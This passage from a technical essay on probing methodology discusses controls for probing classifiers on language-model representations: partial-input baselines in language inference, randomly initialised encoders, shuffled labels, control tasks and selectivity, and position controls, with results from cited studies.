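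Conneau and colleagues avoid the problem by removing the query word. They chose 1,000 mid-frequency words and collected sentences that each contain exactly one of them, and the probe has to identify which. Its only input is the sentence vector, so no second input can leak the answer. They required single-vector input for all ten of their tasks, partly because it makes results easier to interpret. The method is limited to a closed list of words, with about 100 training sentences for each, and doesn't suit questions about how two freely chosen words relate to each other.

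### Deleting, filling or swapping an input

Adi and colleagues deleted the sentence vector, while *Assessing Composition* replaced it with random numbers, which is a slightly different control. There are two other options. The table assumes the experimenter retrains the probe each time.

| What takes the input's place | Size of the probe's input | Noise the probe can overfit | Distribution of the real vectors |
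|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Smaller | None | Lost |
| A constant, such as zeros | Same | None | Lost |
| Fresh random vectors | Same | Yes | Scale only, if matched |
| The real vector of another example | Same | Yes | Kept |

Deleting the sentence vector makes the probe smaller. Adi and colleagues gave their probe as many hidden units as inputs, so with 300-dimensional vectors, the deletion cuts the number of weights between the input and hidden layers from 810,000 to 360,000. This alone could cause a small part of any drop in performance.

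Replacing an input with zeros keeps the probe's layers at their original size without adding noise. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use zeros in *Conditional probing* to measure what a representation *h* adds to a baseline *B*. They train one probe on [*B*; *h*] and another on [*B*; 0], then subtract the second score from the first. If *B* is the query words, the result is the score with all real inputs minus the score with the sentence vector set to zero.

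Giving *B* to both probes can change the result. Hewitt and colleagues measured how much information about part of speech ELMo's two contextual layers add to each word's context-free vector, which served as *B*. When they trained separate probes on each layer and on *B* and subtracted the scores, the first layer added 0.20 bits and the second added 0.16. When the probe on each layer could also read *B*, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. The second layer's gain was smaller with separate probes because that layer had lost information that *B* could supply.

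Random vectors also keep the input the same size, but they can hide a cue. *Assessing Composition* used sentence vectors of 2,400 numbers and 4,000 training examples. Suppose the query words alone allowed 65 per cent accuracy. With 2,400 random numbers added to each example, a linear probe fitted by ordinary least squares would score only about 53 per cent on new examples, because most of its weights would be fitted to noise. On a test set of 1,000 examples, 53 per cent is hard to tell from chance. The paper's probe was a small neural network, so these figures are only a guide. Still, its chance-level score with random sentence vectors is weaker evidence that the query words held no cue than a chance-level score with the vectors deleted would have been. With Adi and colleagues' 300,000 training examples, the drop in accuracy would be negligible. When training data are scarce, the experimenter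 should run the deletion as well.

Swapping gives each example another example's real sentence vector. This preserves everything about the vectors, including their norms and clusters, except their link to the query words and the label, so it is the closest match to the real input. The probe can still overfit the swapped vectors, just as it can overfit random ones.

An experimenter can also keep the trained probe and change the inputs only at test time. Retraining measures how well a probe can perform with the remaining inputs, whereas keeping the probe is an attempt to measure which inputs that probe relies on. But the probe was not trained on inputs like these, so a changed prediction may only reflect their unfamiliarity. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) reject deletion at test time for this reason in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*.

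Swapping at test time has a similar problem. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. In their simulations, random forests and neural networks rated two correlated variables as more important than others with the same true effect. To avoid such problems, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, convert the data to a normal scale, predict each variable from the others and shuffle only the residuals. For a word-order probe, a simpler restriction would be to swap vectors only between sentences that contain both query words.

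### Partial-input baselines in language inference

Researchers have used the same idea to test whole datasets. In natural language inference, a classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). A classifier given only the hypothesis should do no better than always predicting the most common label.

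Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that a simple text classifier given only the hypothesis reached 67.0 per cent accuracy on the Stanford dataset SNLI, against 34.3 per cent for always guessing the most common label. The cues came from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. They saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence for each label. To contradict a caption they often used "nobody" or "sleeping", and to write something it entailed they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal". Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer.

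*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested a neural model given only the hypothesis on ten datasets. On six of them, the model scored higher than always guessing the most common label would, and on the other four it scored exactly the same. On one of the six it scored 86.57 per cent, while the best published result for a model given both sentences was 80.6 per cent.

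Those four results don't rule out dataset artefacts, for a reason Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They altered SNLI by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. Every code word occurs equally often with all three labels, but each combination of two occurs with only one label. A classifier that reads both sentences can therefore get a perfect score without understanding either, even though one that reads a single sentence learns nothing from its code word.

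They also found a cue of this kind in the original data. A BERT classifier scored 70.10 per cent from the hypothesis alone and 74.6 per cent when it could also read the last noun of the premise. Adding the noun corrected 15 per cent of the examples the hypothesis-only version had got wrong. In one of these, the noun is "camera" and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". People in captions tend to smile at cameras, so the classifier correctly answers "contradiction". The noun alone can't predict the label, because every premise in SNLI comes with one hypothesis per label.

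### A cue in the combination

The simplest label of this kind is exclusive or (XOR), which is "yes" when exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is "yes". If both inputs are random, each alone predicts the label no better than chance, but the two together predict it perfectly. The same structure can occur in the data for a word-order probe. Suppose half the sentences in a dataset are statements such as "He is late" and the other half are questions such as "Is he late?"

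| Sentence | Query words | Does the first query word come first? |
|---|---|---|
| He is late. | he, is | Yes |
| He is late. | is, he | No |
| Is he late? | he, is | No |
| Is he late? | is, he | Yes |

The probe scores 50 per cent when the sentence vector is random, because each query has both answers equally often. It also scores 50 per cent when the query is random, because each sentence has both answers equally often. With both inputs real, it can score 100 per cent, which gives the best possible pattern of results for the encoder. But the probe can produce this pattern even if the sentence vector records only the question mark. The four runs can therefore show that the probe combines its inputs, but not that it takes word order from the sentence.

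A linear probe would miss this cue because no straight line can separate the two classes in XOR. It would also miss real word order, for the reason given above.

Hessel and Lee developed a way to measure how much a trained classifier that reads text and images gains from combining the two. For each example, they average the classifier's output over all images with the text fixed, and over all texts with the image fixed. Adding the two averages and subtracting the overall mean gives the closest additive approximation to the classifier. On an artificial task that requires combining the inputs, replacing a neural network with this approximation lowered accuracy from 99.0 per cent to 53.8. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about pictures, a strong model's accuracy fell from 70.3 to 40.5, compared with 23.4 for always giving the most common answer. Applied to a probe, this method would measure the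 same thing as the four runs, but more finely, and it would treat the question mark and real word order alike.

To distinguish such a cue from the target property, the experimenter needs an encoder or dataset that has one without the other. Averaged word vectors keep the question mark but lose word order, so *Assessing Composition* requires them to score at chance on every task that depends on order. They scored 55.0 per cent on its word-order task, about three standard deviations above chance for 1,000 test examples. The paper attributes this to a very slight bias from always asking about one noun and one verb. Both of its runs with random vectors had scored at chance, so the bias probably lies in the combination of the probe's inputs.

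Even this check does not rule out every shortcut. In another of the paper's tasks, the probe predicts whether a given verb is negated in a sentence that has two verbs and one "not". It scored 99.0 per cent with one encoder, 50.9 per cent with averaged vectors and at chance with random vectors. The paper suggests that the encoder may link "not" to the next verb, regardless of how many adverbs come between them. Following that rule is not the same as representing what the negation applies to, but the averaged vectors cannot be used to detect it because the rule depends on word order, which averaging discards.

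### Whether a classifier uses the cue

A high partial-input score shows that a cue exists, but researchers disagree about what this implies about a classifier that reads the full input. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. Three strong models scored 92 to 93 per cent on the first group and 69 to 73 per cent on the second. The team concluded that these models rely heavily on the cues.

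Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, think this goes too far. They took 600 examples that a partial-input or word-count model had got right and rewrote the context to change the correct label, leaving the sentence with the cue unchanged. A model that relied on the cue would keep its old answer. A RoBERTa classifier trained on the full input gave the new label in about three quarters of the cases, but in only 42 per cent of those where the label changed from neutral to entailment, so the title slightly overstates the result.

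Elazar and colleagues automated the test by replacing each premise with one from another example, which nearly always makes the pair unrelated. Across ten datasets, they found that how much a model relies on one part of the input depends mainly on the data. With more worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 was more accurate on the ordinary test but changed its answers less often when the premise was replaced.

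*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that training data mattered just as much for models that judge which step of an AI agent's run caused it to fail. In one benchmark, the agent's written reasoning stops after the faulty step in 310 of 311 runs, so a rule that picks the last step with reasoning is almost always right. GPT-4.1 scored only 58.8 per cent, and lost just 4 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. Small models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100 per cent, and lost between 31 and 99 points after the same change. A probe resembles the fine-tuned models because it learns the task entirely from the dataset that contains the cue.

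## Randomising the encoder instead of its output

A probe trained on an encoder's output can outperform one trained on random vectors by using any information the encoder passes on from the text, whether or not the encoder learned it in training. A stricter control keeps the text and the architecture but gives the encoder random weights, then trains the same probe on its output. The two encoders then differ only in what training did to the weights.

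Experimenters can randomise the whole network or part of it. A language model begins with its word embeddings, a table with one vector for each item in the vocabulary. The layers above combine these vectors into representations that depend on context.

| Random part | What the probe can still use | What a gap to the trained encoder shows |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Word identity, neighbouring words, cues | Training made the property easier to extract |
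| All layers above trained word embeddings | The same, plus learned similarity between words | Training the upper layers made it easier to extract |
| Word embeddings only | Word identity, passed through trained layers | Little, because the trained layers receive unfamiliar input |
| One block of layers | Whatever the other blocks compute | That block contributes to the score |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing findings against several such networks. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond. In the paper's equivalent test, a simple probe on the averaged vectors of a BERT with random weights still predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews with some accuracy.

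### What survives random weights

Random weights scramble the numbers in a vector but roughly preserve the distances between vectors. If a matrix *R* has *k* rows of independent, normally distributed entries with mean 0 and variance 1/*k*, then for any vector *x*, the squared length of *Rx* has mean |*x*|² and a relative standard deviation of √(2/*k*), which is 2.2 per cent when *k* is 4,096. When *x* is the difference between two word vectors, |*x*|² is the squared distance between them, so multiplying both vectors by *R* typically changes that squared distance by about 2 per cent.

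The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma extends this to all pairs of *n* points. The chance of a large error falls exponentially with *k*, so *k* needs to grow only with the logarithm of *n*. To keep every squared distance within a fraction *ε* of its original value, with a failure probability of at most *δ*, it is enough that *k* ≥ (4 ln *n* + 2 ln(1/*δ*)) / (*ε*²/2 − *ε*³/3). For 50,000 word vectors, about 3,030 dimensions keep all squared distances within 20 per cent with a probability of at least 99 per cent, however many dimensions the original vectors had.

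Even the random compression to 64 numbers in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* makes squared distances vary by only about 18 per cent, so the study is right not to treat that compression as a chance baseline.

The lemma covers a single linear map, but a real network also applies non-linear functions, which distort distances further but rarely give two different inputs the same vector. A random encoder also preserves some context. An LSTM computes each state from the current word and the previous state, so a trace of earlier words remains even with random weights. In a transformer, small random weights make the attention scores nearly equal, so each position receives roughly the average of the positions it can see. This gives it weak information about which words surround it.

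*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches the raw dimensions of language models for readable features. With trained weights, the search scored 0.801 on Qwen 3.5-4B, 0.763 on Gemma 3-4B and 0.844 on Mistral 7B, where chance is 0.5. With random weights, the scores were 0.608, 0.603 and 0.679. The paper attributes the above-chance scores of the random networks to similarity between input embeddings that passes through the random layers. Picking the best of many dimensions may also raise the scores, but this effect is hard to measure with only one random network per model.

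### Untrained encoders on grammar

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared an untrained LSTM with LSTMs trained to translate, predict words, predict neighbouring sentences or reproduce their input. They probed for part of speech and for 1,327 finer tags, called CCG supertags, that describe how a word combines with others in its sentence. The probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. They also trained it on just 10 and 1 per cent of the training sentences.

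The table gives accuracy in per cent for the best layer. The trained encoder is a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. "Usual tag" means giving each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training set.

| Probe training data | Part of speech: untrained | Trained | Usual tag | Supertags: untrained | Trained | Usual tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.8 | 96.9 | 89.9 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
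| 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 88.6 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
| 1% | 79.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 | 62.0 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

With all the data, the untrained encoder scored 3.9 points higher on part of speech than guessing each word's usual tag, and the trained encoder scored 7.0 points higher. A random mixture of neighbouring words therefore accounted for more than half of the gain from context. On supertags it accounted for 13.8 of 21.5 points. The untrained encoder also beat every encoder trained to reproduce its input.

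With 1 per cent of the data, roughly 400 sentences, the untrained encoder fell below the usual-tag baseline on both tasks. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe had been recovering neighbouring words from the untrained vectors and memorising which combinations go with which tags. A small training set contains too few combinations for this to work. To test this explanation, they trained probes to predict a neighbouring word from a single vector. The probes did better with vectors from the untrained LSTMs than with vectors from any of the trained ones. The trained encoders' advantage at tagging therefore can't be explained by how well they preserve the exact neighbouring words.

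Studies of whole sentences found equally strong baselines. When the random sentence encoders in *No Training Required* start from pre-trained word vectors, they keep the word similarities learned in that pre-training, and only the step that combines words into a sentence is random. A trained sentence encoder's score is evidence of learned composition only if it is higher than the score of such a random encoder.

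*What do you learn from context?* (2019) used the corresponding control for ELMo, with trained word embeddings and random layers above them. Voita and Titov (2020) repeated it on seven of that paper's tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. The benefit of the random layers depended strongly on the task. For naming the grammatical relation between two words, the random layers achieved 72 per cent of the accuracy gain that trained layers brought over the embeddings alone, but only 16 per cent for labelling phrases.

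### Tasks on which the untrained encoder fails

A probe on an untrained encoder predicts part of speech well because a word and its neighbours largely determine the answer. It should do much worse when the label depends on something an encoder learns in training.

In *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models*, Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2024) trained the language model BART to turn small sets of facts into sentences. BART sometimes leaves out an entity, such as the country where someone lives. Their probe takes BART's vectors for the facts and for one entity, and predicts whether the output will omit that entity. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 0.77 with the trained encoder. With five random encoders, it averaged 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

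The labels record mistakes that the trained BART made, so random weights should hold little information about them beyond what the facts themselves reveal. Faille and colleagues conclude that the probe does not rely on word identity, which a random encoder could have preserved. That conclusion holds only if the vectors they used kept the entity's identity, which may have been lost when they averaged the encoder's output over the entire set of facts. Another of their probes, which detects whether an entity occurs in the facts at all, reached 0.98 with the trained encoder. Running that probe on the random encoders would test whether the identity survived. If it failed there too, the 0.49 would be much weaker evidence against reliance on word identity.

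Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found a similar contrast in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about which class an animal belongs to. All four reached an AUROC of 1.0 with the pre-trained weights, but scored 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.58 with random weights. Bao and colleagues conclude that the truth direction comes from pre-training and that simple probes can't construct one by themselves.

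The result supports the claim that pre-training matters, but it does not show that the direction represents truth. A direction that tracked how often an animal and a class occur together in ordinary text would also disappear with random weights. The comparison also slightly favours the trained model, because Bao and colleagues chose layer 12 for how well it separated true from false statements in that model.

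### What a tie means

Researchers disagree about whether equal scores from trained and untrained encoders indicate a problem and, if so, what the problem is. Pimentel and colleagues prove that an encoder's vectors contain exactly as much information about a label as the sentence does, even when the encoder's weights are random. A perfect probe would therefore score the same on both encoders, and its score would reflect the language rather than the encoder.

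This is a strong objection to treating a probe score as a measure of information content. But real probes are far from perfect, as Pimentel and colleagues' results show. They gave one probe a fastText vector for each English word, built from pieces of the word and trained on a large corpus, and another probe a vector that started at random and identified only the word. Both vectors identify the word, so in theory they leave the same uncertainty about its part of speech. The probes' estimates of that uncertainty were 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.64 bits with the vectors that started at random. The estimates differ because fastText gives similar words similar vectors, which helps a probe with words it has rarely or never seen.

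*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) summarises a decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz. A probe's average loss equals the uncertainty of the labels, minus the information the representation holds about them, plus the error the probe makes in using that information. If two encoders hold the same information, any difference in loss comes from the last term. The untrained-encoder control therefore measures how easily a probe can extract a property. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is reasonable to study, but object that nobody had defined it well.

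Voita and Titov propose a definition based on the number of bits a sender needs to transmit all the labels to a receiver who already has the representations. In their online code, the sender transmits the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without a probe, using log₂ *K* bits each for *K* classes. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block, with −log₂ *p* bits for a label that the probe gave probability *p*. Both sides retrain on all the labels sent so far, and the sender encodes the next block the same way, roughly doubling the data each time. A probe that learns from few examples produces a short code, so the code length summarises the kind of learning curve that Zhang and Bowman measured at three points.

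The table gives their results for ELMo's first layer, with code lengths in kilobits. "Random" means random layers above trained embeddings.

| Task | Accuracy: embeddings | Random | Trained | Code: embeddings | Random | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Phrase labels | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Grammatical relations | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
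| Named entities | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Relations between nouns | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

On part-of-speech tagging, replacing the trained layers with random ones lowers accuracy by 2.1 points, which nearly doubles the error rate from 2.2 to 4.3 per cent. It also makes the code 53 per cent longer, so the two measures differ less than the change in accuracy suggests. Code length adds more information on coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. There the random layers give slightly higher accuracy than the embeddings alone but a longer code, so the probe needed more data to benefit from them.

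Voita and Titov also tried a second code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. The trained encoder again gave the shorter code in almost every case, but on coreference the random second layer's code was shorter, at 54.3 kilobits against 56.8. They conclude that random layers gain less than half as much from context as trained ones. Their results with the online code support this on all seven tasks, but with the second code the random layers' gain in compression was 59 per cent of the trained layers' gain for part of speech and 54 per cent for grammatical relations.

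In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) call it nonsensical that random representations should match or beat trained ones, and they attribute such results to overfitting. They think each representation should be tested with the probe that suits it best, with a penalty for needless complexity. They score a representation by its Bayesian evidence, the probability of the observed labels averaged over all the probe settings that were plausible in advance. A very flexible probe spreads its probability over many possible labellings and so assigns less to the real one. Across 28 tasks, random representations never had higher evidence than pre-trained ones.

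Their case against unregularised probes is good. Even a linear probe on BERT overfitted German part of speech when its weight penalty was too small. But the experiments did not include an untrained encoder. They used a fresh random vector for each example and a fixed random vector for each word, neither of which contains any context. Overfitting also can't explain why Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM scored 3.9 points above the usual-tag baseline on held-out sentences, since fitting noise doesn't help with new data. It could partly explain a tie between trained and untrained encoders, by lowering the trained encoder's score. Voita and Titov ran the closest test of that, since evidence and description length are equivalent for a probabilistic probe, and the trained encoder nearly always won.

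Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, doubt that a probe reveals grammar even when it does much better on the trained encoder than on a randomised one. Under their context-only hypothesis, the probe might succeed using only the identity of nearby words, which the encoder has stored in each vector. To show that this is plausible, they trained a small probe to identify a token's neighbouring words from a vocabulary of 8,282. Using BERT's best layers, it identified the next word 62.3 per cent of the time and the previous word 51.2 per cent, compared with at most about 12 per cent using the embedding layer.

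To reject the context-only hypothesis, an experimenter would need a baseline that matches the trained encoder in everything except grammar. Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that a randomised encoder doesn't meet this requirement, because an encoder may also learn during training to compress context better or to keep different parts of it. They find the same problem with random word vectors, random labels and context-free embeddings, and doubt that a suitable baseline can exist until researchers fully understand the encoder.

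Zhang and Bowman's neighbour test partly answers this objection, because their trained encoders retained the identity of neighbouring words less well than random ones but still gave better tagging. However, a vector might record only that a word like "the" came before, not which word, and so fail the neighbour test but still help with tagging. As Kunz and Kuhlmann say, the field has no definition that settles whether such information counts as context or as grammar. Their critique is decisive against the claim that a probe has found linguistic structure, but it does not affect the weaker claim, which they accept, that training made a property easier to learn from the vectors.

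Kunz and Kuhlmann also warn against relying on small training sets to distinguish encoders. In their tests on grammatical relations, BERT's embedding layer beat its sixth layer with up to 1,024 training examples, probably because common words such as "the" are easier to recognise there. ELMo's embeddings overtook its first layer for up to 2,048 examples when they joined each embedding to a copy of itself to match the first layer's length. 1,024 examples are only half a per cent of Voita and Titov's data for grammatical relations. Many probes of current language models train on no more than that, so for them a learning curve is safer than a score at one training-set size.

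### Running the control on a current language model

The experimenter builds the model from its configuration without loading the trained weights, so that its weights get the initialisation its designers chose. Comparing a version with random embeddings to one with trained embeddings shows how much learned word similarity contributes. The tokeniser, prompt format and token position should match those of the trained model.

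Scale matters here for the same reason as with random vectors. A common scheme draws initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, which gives a 4,096-dimensional embedding a norm of about 1.3, and trained vectors can be much larger. The remedy is to tune the penalty separately for each encoder and to standardise every dimension using the mean and standard deviation of that encoder's vectors on the probe's training examples. The model's normalisation layers stay in place at their initial settings.

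If the experimenter picks the trained model's best layer on validation data, the untrained model's best layer should be picked the same way. Comparisons between layers also need the untrained control. In Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs, the first layer tagged parts of speech about 3 points better than the second, although neither layer had been trained. A similar pattern in a trained encoder may therefore come partly from the architecture.

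A random network's score depends on which random weights were drawn. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test that ranks the trained model's score among those of *B* random networks. The smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so a result below 0.05 requires at least 20 random networks, and with five the minimum is about 0.17. But the rank doesn't reflect the size of the gap. Faille and colleagues' trained encoder scored 14 standard deviations above the average of their five random ones, which is convincing without a *p*-value.

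The networks need no training, so each draw requires only one pass over the probing data and the fitting of a probe. For very large models, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests alternatives that need less compute, such as reinitialising one block or applying a random rotation to the representation. Rotation is useless as a baseline for an ordinary linear probe because it doesn't change the score. If *Q* is the rotation, the weights *Qw* give the same result on *Qh* as *w* gives on *h*, and *Qw* has the same length as *w*, so the score stays the same even with a penalty on squared weights. Rotation can only test claims about individual dimensions.

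A low score from the untrained model is ambiguous until the experimenter has checked that its vectors still encode the text, which can be done by training a second probe to predict the current or previous word from them. If the second probe succeeds while the probe for the target property stays at chance, the words were available, but the first probe could not extract the property from them with the data it had. If both fail, the random network may have lost the text, and its score is no more informative than one from random vectors.

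## Randomising the labels or the probe's direction

The controls so far change the vectors that the probe reads. An experimenter can instead keep the encoder's real vectors and randomise the labels the probe must predict or, if the probe is a single direction, replace that direction with a random one. These controls take little compute because the encoder processes the text only once. But some common versions would give the same result whatever the encoder had learned.

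### Two kinds of random label

The simplest method is to shuffle the real labels across all examples, so two occurrences of a word no longer have related labels. A control task instead gives every occurrence of a word type the same random label. The table shows a possible outcome of each method for the sentences "they love music" and "love is blind".

| Word | Real label | Shuffled across examples | One random label per word type |
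|---|---|---|---|
| they | pronoun | noun | verb |
| love | verb | adjective | noun |
| music | noun | verb | noun |
| love | noun | pronoun | noun |
| is | verb | noun | pronoun |
| blind | adjective | verb | verb |

After the labels are shuffled, nothing the probe learns in training carries over to held-out examples. For a probe with one input, shuffling the labels is equivalent to shuffling the representations. If the shuffle *π* gives each vector *h*ᵢ the label *z*_π(i), then leaving the labels in place and applying the inverse shuffle to the vectors produces the same pairs in a different order. Shuffled labels therefore serve the same purpose as the random-vector baseline and give the same expected scores. They also use the real vectors, so the experimenter doesn't have to match their scale.

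Shuffling the labels is not equivalent to shuffling the sentence vectors when a probe has several inputs. In a word-order probe, shuffling the labels removes their relationship to the query words as well as to the sentence vector. The score therefore falls to chance even if the query words alone would have given the right answer two times in three. Shuffling only the sentence vectors would show that the query words predict the labels.

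Unlike shuffling labels across examples, a control task can show how well the probe memorises words, because each word keeps its random label in new sentences.

Some papers treat control tasks and label shuffling as the same method. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, cite Hewitt and Liang on the importance of a control task, but their own control shuffles the labels. Their probe took the vectors of two countries and predicted whether the countries share a border. Across six language models, it was right 81 to 87 per cent of the time, against 49 to 52 per cent with shuffled labels. They call the difference selectivity, but it is the probe's lead over chance.

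The probe may have memorised facts about single countries. For example, the answer is "no" for every pair that includes an island nation with no land borders. If the same countries appeared in both the training and test pairs, memorising such facts would raise the test score, and the shuffle would not reveal this. A closer equivalent of a control task would randomly swap the countries' names on the map, giving each country a consistent but invented set of neighbours.

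### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang drew each word type's random label from the real frequencies of the 45 part-of-speech tags, which keeps the label proportions similar. They also built a control for a second task, in which the probe finds the word that a given word depends on in the sentence's grammatical tree. Because the answer is a position and sentences differ in length, they gave each word type one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word or to the last word.

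No probe can reach perfect accuracy on a control task, because training provides no information about the labels of unseen words. If a share *s* of the held-out tokens belong to word types from the training set, and the probe's accuracy on the rest is *c*, its maximum accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*. With *s* at 95 per cent and *c* at 15 per cent, that is 95.75 per cent. If the split keeps each word type on one side only, *s* is zero and control accuracy falls to chance, so selectivity no longer tests for memorisation.

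The table gives Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent. The simplest probe is linear for part of speech. For grammatical dependency it is bilinear, which is the equivalent for pairs of words. The hidden layers have 1,000 units each, except in the restricted probe, which has 10 hidden units for part of speech and a weight penalty for dependency.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity | Dependency | Control | Selectivity |
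|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| One hidden layer, restricted | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe improves accuracy by 0.1 points on part-of-speech tagging and by 21.6 points on the control task. The larger probe's score is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, since the probe could have memorised most of the words. Its mistakes also suggest that it works differently from the linear probe. It often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the corpus labels it as singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe detects plural words and proper nouns separately and then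 combines the two.

The usual remedy for an overly powerful probe is dropout, which switches off random inputs or units during training. Dropout had little effect on selectivity for part of speech, and with two hidden layers selectivity fell from 4.2 to 3.4. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also improved selectivity for part of speech, but for dependency it considerably reduced accuracy on the real task.

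A selectivity of 26.0 is mainly useful for comparison with another probe or layer on the same task. It does not measure how much of the score comes from the encoder, because random labels are harder to memorise than real ones. Words with similar vectors often share a real tag but get unrelated random labels, so a linear probe that memorises 71.2 per cent of the random labels may well memorise more of the real ones.

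ELMo's second layer and the untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors nearly tied on part of speech, at 96.6 and 96.3 per cent, but selectivity was 31.4 for the second layer and 20.6 for the untrained LSTM. The gap was wider because the probe learned 65.2 per cent of the random labels from the second layer, against 75.7 per cent from the untrained LSTM. Even with a control accuracy of 65.2 per cent, however, the probe could still be memorising many words.

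Selectivity casts doubt on the common finding that ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech better than its second. Probes on the first layer are slightly more accurate, at 97.2 per cent compared with 96.6, but selectivity is 5.4 points higher on the second. The first layer's higher accuracy may come from vectors that make words easier to recognise.

### What control accuracy depends on

Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe can learn a control task, since the labels are random. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this with GPT-2. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that has no separate classifier and instead puts a series of trained vectors, called a prefix, before the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the label. They then repeated the comparison on a GPT-2 with random weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Always answering with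 the most common label would score 12.6 on part-of-speech tagging and 6.6 on the control task.

| Method | Trained GPT-2: part of speech | Control | Selectivity | Random GPT-2: part of speech | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| Neural network | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 | 2.2 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |

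On the trained model, the prefix has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, which suggests that it does the most learning of its own. But on the random model it learns almost nothing beyond the most common label, which suggests that it does little. Li and colleagues point out that control accuracy falls for all three methods when the weights are random. Control accuracy must therefore depend on the representation as well as the probe.

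They are right, and Hewitt and Liang's own comparison of layers relies on the same fact. The two results for the prefix are also compatible, because the prefix works through GPT-2's own layers. It can memorise words well when those layers are trained and can do very little when they are random. Control accuracy therefore can't be treated as a fixed property of a probe that carries over from one encoder to another.

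Random weights made words easier to memorise in Hewitt and Liang's experiment but harder in Li and colleagues'. A likely reason is that Hewitt and Liang gave their untrained LSTM ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights.

### Controls for position

A probe can also exploit where in a text a vector comes from. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) probed hidden states from chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes before its answer. They gave LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions from 25 tasks, saved the hidden state at every token of the reasoning, and inserted each state into a new run in which the model had to answer immediately. Each state's label records whether the model then answered correctly. It did so for 17 per cent of LLaMA's states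 and 28 per cent of Qwen's. On questions it had not trained on, a linear probe predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen.

States from early in the reasoning lead to a correct answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore work out a state's position and predict the success rate at that position. Mehrafarin and Konstas designed two controls for this:

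- The origin control gives all states at the same position one random label. It is a control task with positions in place of word types. Probes scored 0.615 on LLaMA and 0.599 on Qwen, so the states do reveal something about their position.
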